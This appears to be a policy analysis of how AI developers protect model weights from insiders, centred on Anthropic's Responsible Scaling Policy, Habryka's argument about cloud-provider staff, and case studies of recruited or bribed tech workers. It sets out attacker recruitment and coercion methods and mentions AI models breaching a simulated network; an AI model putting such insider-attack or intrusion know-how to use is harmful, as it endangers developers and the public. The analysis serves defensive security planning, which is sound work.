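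Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied at the time, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The policy covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees," and state programs that attack widely without singling out a target. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, including those that compromise an insider. It also excludes about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

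A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrows the promise further. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders but not against "sophisticated" or state-compromised ones. A sophisticated insider is one who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker without access would still be a basic insider.

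The exclusion was much narrower until Anthropic changed the policy on May 14, 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

ASL-3 is therefore weaker than RAND's SL3 on insiders. RAND's example of an insider is a senior researcher, who would normally count as a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 and still miss one of the main aims of SL3.

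### How the plan treated cloud providers

Anthropic's commitment still applied when the weights were on someone else's machines. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers as one kind of supply chain attack. It also says that partners must have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's, including code review by several people, role-based access, audit logs, and approval of access for model deployments. The required controls also include "insider threat protections," so Anthropic evidently considered the risk of dishonest employees at its partners.

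It did not publish how it decides whether a partner's controls are equivalent. A provider could arguably have everything on the list and still give its engineers root access whenever a manager approves. RAND's supplier requirement is similarly vague, but RAND also limits who can read or copy the weights.

The rest of the plan is mostly about Anthropic's own offices and staff. Its examples of physical attacks are breaking into offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, and coercing employees. It does not mention a technician at a cloud provider's server rack. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. But a cloud provider's engineer with root access to a rented host could read the weights from memory without going through these steps.

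Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. Like RAND's output limits, they would not stop a technician from copying the weights to a drive.

### Habryka's argument

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* has four steps:

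1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and nothing in the policy exempts teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centers without special precautions.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could get an espionage team physical access to a machine that holds the weights. The company could alter its access logs, for example, or secretly direct a new copy of the model to a different machine.
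4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka thought the policy's exemption for about ten very capable groups does not cover companies the size of Amazon and Google, because it is for groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks from unknown software flaws. A company that owns the machine doesn't need such an attack. And if companies of this size counted, far more than ten organizations would be exempt.

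Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. The post's discussion gives a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka also did not consider Anthropic's choice of providers especially reckless, but objected that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised to do.

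### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, though he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

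Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope for the same reason. Karnofsky took "insider" to include people at partner companies, citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On this view, it makes sense to treat everyone with authorized access alike because they are all hard to defend against and a company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and well vetted. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. The main worry at ASL-3 was individuals and small groups of terrorists.

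Habryka answered that nobody consulted outside Anthropic had read "insider" that way. People had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, but the broad meaning would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Under that meaning, Anthropic could even send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and still comply, because that person would be an insider. Another commenter searched RAND's 2024 report and found that almost every passage on insider threats mentions only employees.

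Karnofsky then conceded that the exclusion was meant for people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights." The difference matters a lot for cloud staff, because a technician who is allowed to open a server has access to the system but no authority to take or inspect the weights. Under Karnofsky's narrower definition, Anthropic had promised to guard against that technician after all. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but was not confident.

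### Whether the argument succeeds

The exchange ended with three possible meanings of "insider." The table shows how each would apply to people at a cloud provider. The results are an interpretation of the policy's wording, not Anthropic's own.

| Who takes the weights | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders include provider staff with access to the machines | Insiders include provider staff only if authorized to access the weights |
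|---|---|---|---|
| Provider employee with no access to the machines | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Technician or engineer with access to the machines, acting alone | Probably covered | Excluded | Probably covered |
| Provider's espionage team, backed by an executive | Covered | Unclear | Covered, unless authorized |
| Provider engineer working for a state that targets Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

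A lone thief at a provider is only "probably" covered because the listed attackers don't include one, though the general promise to resist most attackers seems to apply. Under the middle reading, it is unclear whether the espionage team is covered, because its members would count both as corporate spies, who are covered, and as insiders, who are excluded.

The wording favors Habryka's reading. The policy attaches the footnote to "internal employees," an odd phrase for people who work at Amazon, and deals with partners' environments in a separate requirement. Karnofsky's final definition gives the same result for most provider staff. So Habryka was probably right that Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from them.

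It is harder to show that Anthropic broke the promise. Habryka inferred from Claude's availability that the weights were in ordinary data centers, but Anthropic may have private arrangements with its providers. The designs published by AWS, Google and Microsoft give the argument some support, since they describe no rule against technicians working alone. Still, reading an accelerator's memory takes more than opening the case. The word "most" also gives Anthropic some room, since it could fail to stop three very large companies and still be highly protected against most attackers.

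The argument therefore shows that the commitment is badly worded more than it proves a violation. An outsider could not tell whether the commitment was violated without knowing how the providers handle these particular machines, which Anthropic would not disclose.

Anthropic excluded the case in which a foreign state targeting the company recruits the provider's engineer, however "insider" is read.

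### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no list of attackers, no definition of an insider and no separate requirement for partners' environments. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections.

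The new policy also recommends that developers across the industry be able to argue strongly that theft of their models' weights will not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for these models but does not guarantee it. The recommendation focuses more on who ends up with the weights than on who takes them, so it would cover a bribed technician selling them to a small terrorist group, regardless of who employed the technician.

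For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4," but says it cannot commit to this recommendation unless other developers do the same. None of the cloud designs scored earlier meets all the SL4 tests.

According to one passage, companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, so they would presumably belong to such a regime. This could remove Habryka's scenario from the threat model, because their executives would no longer count as potential thieves, although a dishonest technician acting alone still might.

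The policy also refers to "malicious employees and other insiders" in its recommendations for models that can automate AI research, which suggests that an insider need not be an employee. But its proposed measures apply to the developer's employees and contractors, and it does not say whether a cloud company's staff count as contractors.

The old policy also required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes security goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and regular risk reports. If its protections change from what a report describes, it must track and disclose noteworthy differences.

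In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 and still defines them by their access to systems that process weights, the wording Karnofsky had been unable to explain. Anthropic now also justifies the exclusion by saying that defending against these insiders, and against the most capable states, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved." In 2025, it had justified excluding targeted state attacks by saying that the model would not help those attackers much. The newer reason is more worrying for anyone concerned about cloud staff, because Anthropic is conceding that its defenses are not yet sufficient.

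The same report lists ten notable security controls, and most of them govern Anthropic's own accounts, devices and employees. For example, the cloud rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. This should stop a thief with a stolen Anthropic password, but a cloud provider's engineer with root access to the host does not need a password.

At the time, Anthropic offered its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, through the commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also ran a government version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. The most capable government version was based on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic's most valuable weights were not on the most restricted clouds.

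Later revisions have changed little on this point. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, redefines some of the dangerous capabilities but keeps the same recommendations on weight security.

### Plans for Anthropic's own data centers

In October 2026, Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security to a list of security improvements that it aims to mostly complete by July 2027. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centers and runs more of its models on bare metal.

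In a data center that Anthropic runs itself, the technicians would be its own employees or contractors, so they would much more clearly count as insiders. Anthropic could also choose how to screen them and whether they may work alone. They would still have physical access to the machines, though, and many would be sophisticated insiders under the ASL-3 definition, whom Anthropic does not yet claim to stop.

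Anthropic has also built a small prototype of its research systems with extreme security measures, including isolated networks. The company mainly measured how much productivity its researchers would lose and put less work into physical security. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future."

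Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier plans, shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. It instead chose to work on the secure research prototype and on a way to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Such verification helps detect tampering with a model but does not prevent anyone from copying the model.

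### Other developers

Other developers besides Anthropic have made commitments about weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds commitments on weight security in 11 policies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have safety policies, and each either runs a large cloud or has a parent company that does.

Whether a developer's promise to guard against insiders covers cloud staff depends partly on who owns the machines. When Google runs its own model in its own data center, the technicians work for the same company as the researchers, so a commitment to guard against employees would naturally include them. If the same technicians repair a server that Anthropic rents, they are outsiders to Anthropic, and a promise about "insiders" might not cover them. A developer that rents most of its machines has to say explicitly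 whether its promise includes cloud staff.

A contract such as OpenAI's with CoreWeave can fill part of the gap, but its ban on access is CoreWeave's promise to OpenAI. The ban gives OpenAI a legal remedy after a theft but does not commit OpenAI to checking that CoreWeave's engineers are technically unable to read the weights.

Habryka suggested simple fixes to Anthropic's policy that would work for any developer. Habryka thought the best fix was to state openly that the policy does not cover major compute providers. Otherwise, a developer could use a word other than "insider" for the people it excludes, or at least define the term. An open exemption would be awkward to publish because customers and attackers would learn where the protection ends. But a developer that does intend to guard against cloud staff could say so in one sentence, and then explain which of them can still reach the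 weights.

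## State recruitment and coercion of insiders

A foreign state recruiting a cloud provider's engineer is the only case that Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded under every interpretation. The experts behind RAND's security levels thought such recruitment would usually work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines the levels, scores each method of getting closer to the weights from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises that limit by 20 percentage points.

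| Method | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Extortion | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Placing a candidate | 1 (up to 20%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Vendors with access to information | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 4 (60–80%) |

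These percentages are for one operation against an average technology company that has only SL1 security. At SL1, employees get little more than basic security training, so a cloud company that screens and monitors its staff should be harder to penetrate. An attack also counts as successful if it directly brings the attacker closer to the weights. A bribed employee who hands over one useful password would count, so 60 to 80 percent is not the chance that the weights are stolen.

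A state that fails can try again. If a provider's defenses cut the chance of success to 10 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would still have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and Nevo and colleagues report that opinions varied widely on human intelligence and supply chain attacks.

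The vendor scores are lower than the bribery scores, perhaps because the average technology company has no vendor with access to anything very valuable. A frontier developer that rents its machines has at least one such vendor, so the vendor scores may be too low for that developer. An attacker who bribes a cloud technician uses both methods at once.

### How recruiters approach people

Nevo and colleagues point out that recruiters do not have to reveal who they are or what they want. Many employees would refuse a foreign agent who openly asked them to betray their company, and some would report the approach. A recruiter can instead choose a story that fits the employee's own views. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help somebody who claims to be slowing it down.

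The employee may not realize that the payment is a bribe. One of the study's examples is paying somebody to try a demo product. A recruiter could use the same trick on a data center technician by offering a fee to test a new diagnostic device on a server.

Extortion often begins with a small favor, such as copying a file that seems harmless. The attacker then tells the employee that this was a serious offense and threatens to report them unless they do more. Attackers can also threaten violence, including against relatives. Even minor criminals can find out where someone lives, which helps explain why OC3 attackers score as high as ordinary state operations.

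Placing an agent in a company takes longer and costs more than recruiting an existing employee, so it suits states better than criminals. A state trains the agent, helps them become a strong applicant and waits for them to be hired. The training doesn't have to be for a particular company because employers look for similar things. A state could therefore use somebody it had trained years before it chose the target.

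### What a state adds to an insider

A dishonest technician acting alone is an OC3 threat, which SL3 is meant to stop. If a state directs the same technician, their access is the same but they have much more help, so the operation belongs to OC4 or OC5 and stopping it requires SL4 or SL5.

A technician working alone has to work out which machines hold the weights, find a way to read them, get the data out and avoid arrest. A state can supply a device that another team has built and tested on the same model of server, or software flaws that nobody else knows about. Nevo and colleagues score OC3 attackers at 2, OC4 at 4 and OC5 at 5 for having a large stock of such flaws, and at 1, 2 and 3 respectively for breaking the physical protections on secure hardware.

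Whether the operation is OC4 or OC5 depends on how much the state invests in it. A frontier model could plausibly be valuable enough to justify an OC5 operation.

Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how much effort states will put into using one maintenance worker. Nevo and colleagues cite a Yahoo News report that the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB device. The attackers had already compromised five of the plant's vendors. A modern AI data center depends on at least as many outside suppliers.

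A provider that catches a bribed technician may not know what level of attacker paid the bribe. The technician may not know either, if the recruiter lied. It would be risky to assume that an insider is a lone thief just because there is no visible sign of a state.

### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

The best-documented case of a state recruiting technology workers is probably Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees. In 2013, Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, to work with influential users in the Middle East and North Africa. His job gave him access to Profile Viewer, a tool that showed users' private email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

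The federal appeals court opinion in *United States v. Abouammo* (9th Cir. 2024) describes how the relationship developed. In June 2014, Abouammo arranged an office tour for a group that included Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Binasaker first asked for help with ordinary matters, such as verifying the prince's account. In London that December, he gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

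Abouammo looked up that account repeatedly from December 2014 to February 2015. Binasaker sent three payments of $100,000 each, the first to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. The other two arrived after Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. Abouammo later told the FBI that he left partly because of "mounting pressure" from Saudi government contacts, so he may have felt coerced as well as rewarded.

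He had also introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah. Prosecutors' 2019 complaint describes Alzabarah as a site reliability engineer, whose job was to keep Twitter's systems running. That role is much closer to a cloud engineer's than Abouammo's was. After meeting Binasaker in May 2015, Alzabarah repeatedly looked up the same anonymous account.

Twitter had records of these searches but learned about the recruitment from a warning in late 2015. After the company questioned Alzabarah, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and got a job at a foundation belonging to the prince.

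Abouammo denied passing on any private data. The trial judge found no direct evidence that he had, but a significant amount of circumstantial evidence, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes. The appeals court upheld the convictions but vacated his 42-month sentence and ordered a new one. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court then reversed the judgment on one charge, for faking an invoice during an FBI interview. The court held that this charge should have been tried in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and did not question whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

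Saudi Arabia wanted a few phone numbers and email addresses, which the Twitter employees could read on a screen. Model weights are far larger and harder to take. But the case shows that a state can recruit two employees of the same US company, and that the first recruit can lead it to the second.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The Linwei Ding case involved material closer to AI weights, but its link to a state is much weaker. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing documents three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The documents described the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train large models.

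VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages by uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers.

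The original indictment, from March 2024, explains why Google took so long to notice. Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google spotted a separate upload in December 2023, but accepted his explanation and his written assurance that he had deleted the files. Later that month, it learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads.

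In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that no evidence at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

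Ding's theft convictions stood. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, plus two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the US government sanctioned his company and four entities connected to a Chinese investment firm.

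It would therefore be wrong to cite Ding as an engineer whom China recruited, but his case is still useful because a state can benefit from a theft it did not arrange. VOA Chinese reports that he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government and said he planned to help China get internationally competitive computing power. Programs like this can encourage people to steal without anyone ordering them to.

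For weights, the case is only suggestive, because Ding took documents, which are small enough to hide in ordinary traffic.

### North Korean workers

North Korea places its own people in foreign companies, mostly to earn money. The workers apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or invented identities. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them switched on, so the workers appear to be logging in from there.

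Christina Chapman, one such helper, ran a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona. The US Justice Department says that between 2020 and 2023 she helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, including a Silicon Valley technology company and an aerospace manufacturer, and that the scheme earned over $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

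The state doesn't need to bribe these workers because they already work for it. They get whatever access the job provides, which for a software engineer can include source code and internal systems. The scheme can therefore bring in stolen secrets as well as wages. In a related case, US prosecutors said in 2025 that an overseas worker had reached export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI equipment.

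KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, said in July 2024 that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. The new engineer's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security team noticed and cut off the machine within about half an hour, but a more patient agent would have behaved normally for months. The company said that no data was lost.

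The scheme partly supports the high scores for placing candidates, at least in remote jobs. It would work much less well for data center technicians, who have to work in person. Engineers who administer a cloud provider's hosts often work remotely, and some can get root access.

### Bribed contractors at Coinbase

In a May 2025 filing with US regulators, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that criminals had paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States to collect customer information. No state is known to have been involved. The support staff could see names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not passwords or the keys that control customers' money.

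The criminals planned to impersonate Coinbase and trick its customers. They also demanded $20 million to keep quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay. The company told the state of Maine that the breach began in December 2024 and affected about 69,000 people. It estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

Coinbase's monitoring had detected some of the staff looking at data they did not need, and the company had fired them. But Coinbase did not realize that these incidents were part of a single campaign until the ransom demand arrived in May, more than four months after the breach began.

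This case fits the OC3 bribery score well. The criminals wanted something that fairly junior support workers already had, so they did not need to corrupt anyone senior. The equivalent at a cloud company would be a modestly paid contractor who replaces failed parts and has physical access to servers worth millions of dollars.

### Detection came too late

Twitter, Google and Coinbase all had logs that showed some of the misuse in these cases. The logs helped investigators afterwards but did not stop the thefts. A theft of weights could be over within minutes, so a developer would need controls that block copying.

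None of these cases involved model weights, and there appears to be no public case of a state recruiting a cloud technician to steal them. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that this has not happened, because many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Legal orders to a company

A government can also compel the provider itself. This differs from bribing or threatening an employee because managers know about the order and can tell staff to comply. A rule that two people must approve each action helps against a bribed engineer, since the second person may refuse, but it gives almost no protection against a legal order because both people would be following instructions.

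Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends outside China. Within China, it means an agency could ask an engineer at a foreign company's local office for help without bribing or openly threatening them. This is one reason Microsoft's use of engineers in China, supervised by digital escorts, alarmed US officials.

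A provider should consider where its staff live, because an agency can put more pressure on people if they or their families are within its reach. The law is not evidence that a particular Chinese employee has cooperated or would do so.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers that receive a valid order to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Congress was mainly concerned with emails and other stored communications, and it is unclear how the act would apply to a customer's model in the memory of a rented server. A provider that cannot read the model has little to hand over unless a court can make it build a way to do so.

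In 2016, the FBI got a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public. The FBI withdrew its request after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether a company has to write such software.

Nevo and colleagues include a related method, in which some or all of an organization's leaders agree to give an attacker access. They score it 2 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. They mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, but they warn that protecting weights will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home.

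Coercion matters when developers put clusters abroad, because the host country's government has power over the building and everyone who works there. It might act without a legal order. According to Nevo and colleagues, soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Technicians under that kind of threat cannot protect the weights, however loyal they are. Encryption would help if they had no way to get the key.

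### Stolen staff accounts

An attacker who takes over an engineer's account can do most of what that engineer can do remotely. In 2022, hackers breached Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through one of its vendors, affecting as many as 366 of Okta's customers. Nevo and colleagues give OC3 attackers the maximum score of 5 both for tricking people into revealing their logins and for expanding access once inside.

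AI is making this route easier. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

Many defenses work against both stolen accounts and dishonest employees. If an engineer's account cannot read customer memory, neither the engineer nor a hacker can use it to do so. If two people have to approve a command, a hacker needs two accounts. But an attacker cannot use a stolen account to open a server or swap a cable, so a recruited technician is still valuable for attacks that require physical access. A recruited employee can also explain away suspicious behavior, as Ding did for a while.

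### How staff numbers affect the risk

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real provider. If 200 people could help steal the weights, and each had a 0.5 percent chance of cooperating with an attacker, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would cooperate is 0.995^200, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one person would cooperate is therefore about 63 percent.

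| People with useful access | At least one cooperates | At least two cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |

Reducing the group from 200 people to 20 makes an attacker about seven times less likely to find one insider who would cooperate, and almost 60 times less likely to find two. A two-person rule is therefore much more effective in a small team. With 200 people, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding two who would cooperate, although both would also need to be in the right jobs at the right time.

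Twenty is also the largest number of people who may copy the weights at SL3. A provider can lower the 0.5 percent as well as the number of people, which is the purpose of the staff tiers in the draft SL5 standard.

Attackers look for somebody with debts, a grievance or family in a country where the state has influence, rather than waiting for random volunteers. Suppose one member of the 20-person team is in serious financial trouble and has a 50 percent chance of accepting a bribe. An attacker who can identify that person has at least a 50 percent chance of success, not 9.5 percent. The small team helps only if the provider notices the problem first, which should be easier with 20 people than with 200.

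One recruit can also lead to another, as happened at Twitter. Suppose that when exactly one person cooperates, they have a 20 percent chance of recruiting a colleague. In the 20-person team, the chance of at least two insiders rises from 0.45 percent to about 2.3 percent, roughly five times as high. In the group of 200, it rises only from 26 to 34 percent. The small team is still much safer, but it loses part of its advantage because people who work closely together are well placed to recruit each other.

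Pressure can also affect many people at once. If one maintenance company employs every technician on a site, an attacker who controls that company could place several agents there together. Requiring the two people to come from different employers would make this harder. For example, a provider's engineer and a member of the developer's staff would have different managers and probably different friends.

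Employees who report suspicious approaches make targeting riskier for the attacker. If each person had a 5 percent chance of reporting an approach, an attacker who approached all 200 employees would almost certainly be exposed. An attacker who approached only the three most promising people would have an 86 percent chance of not being reported.
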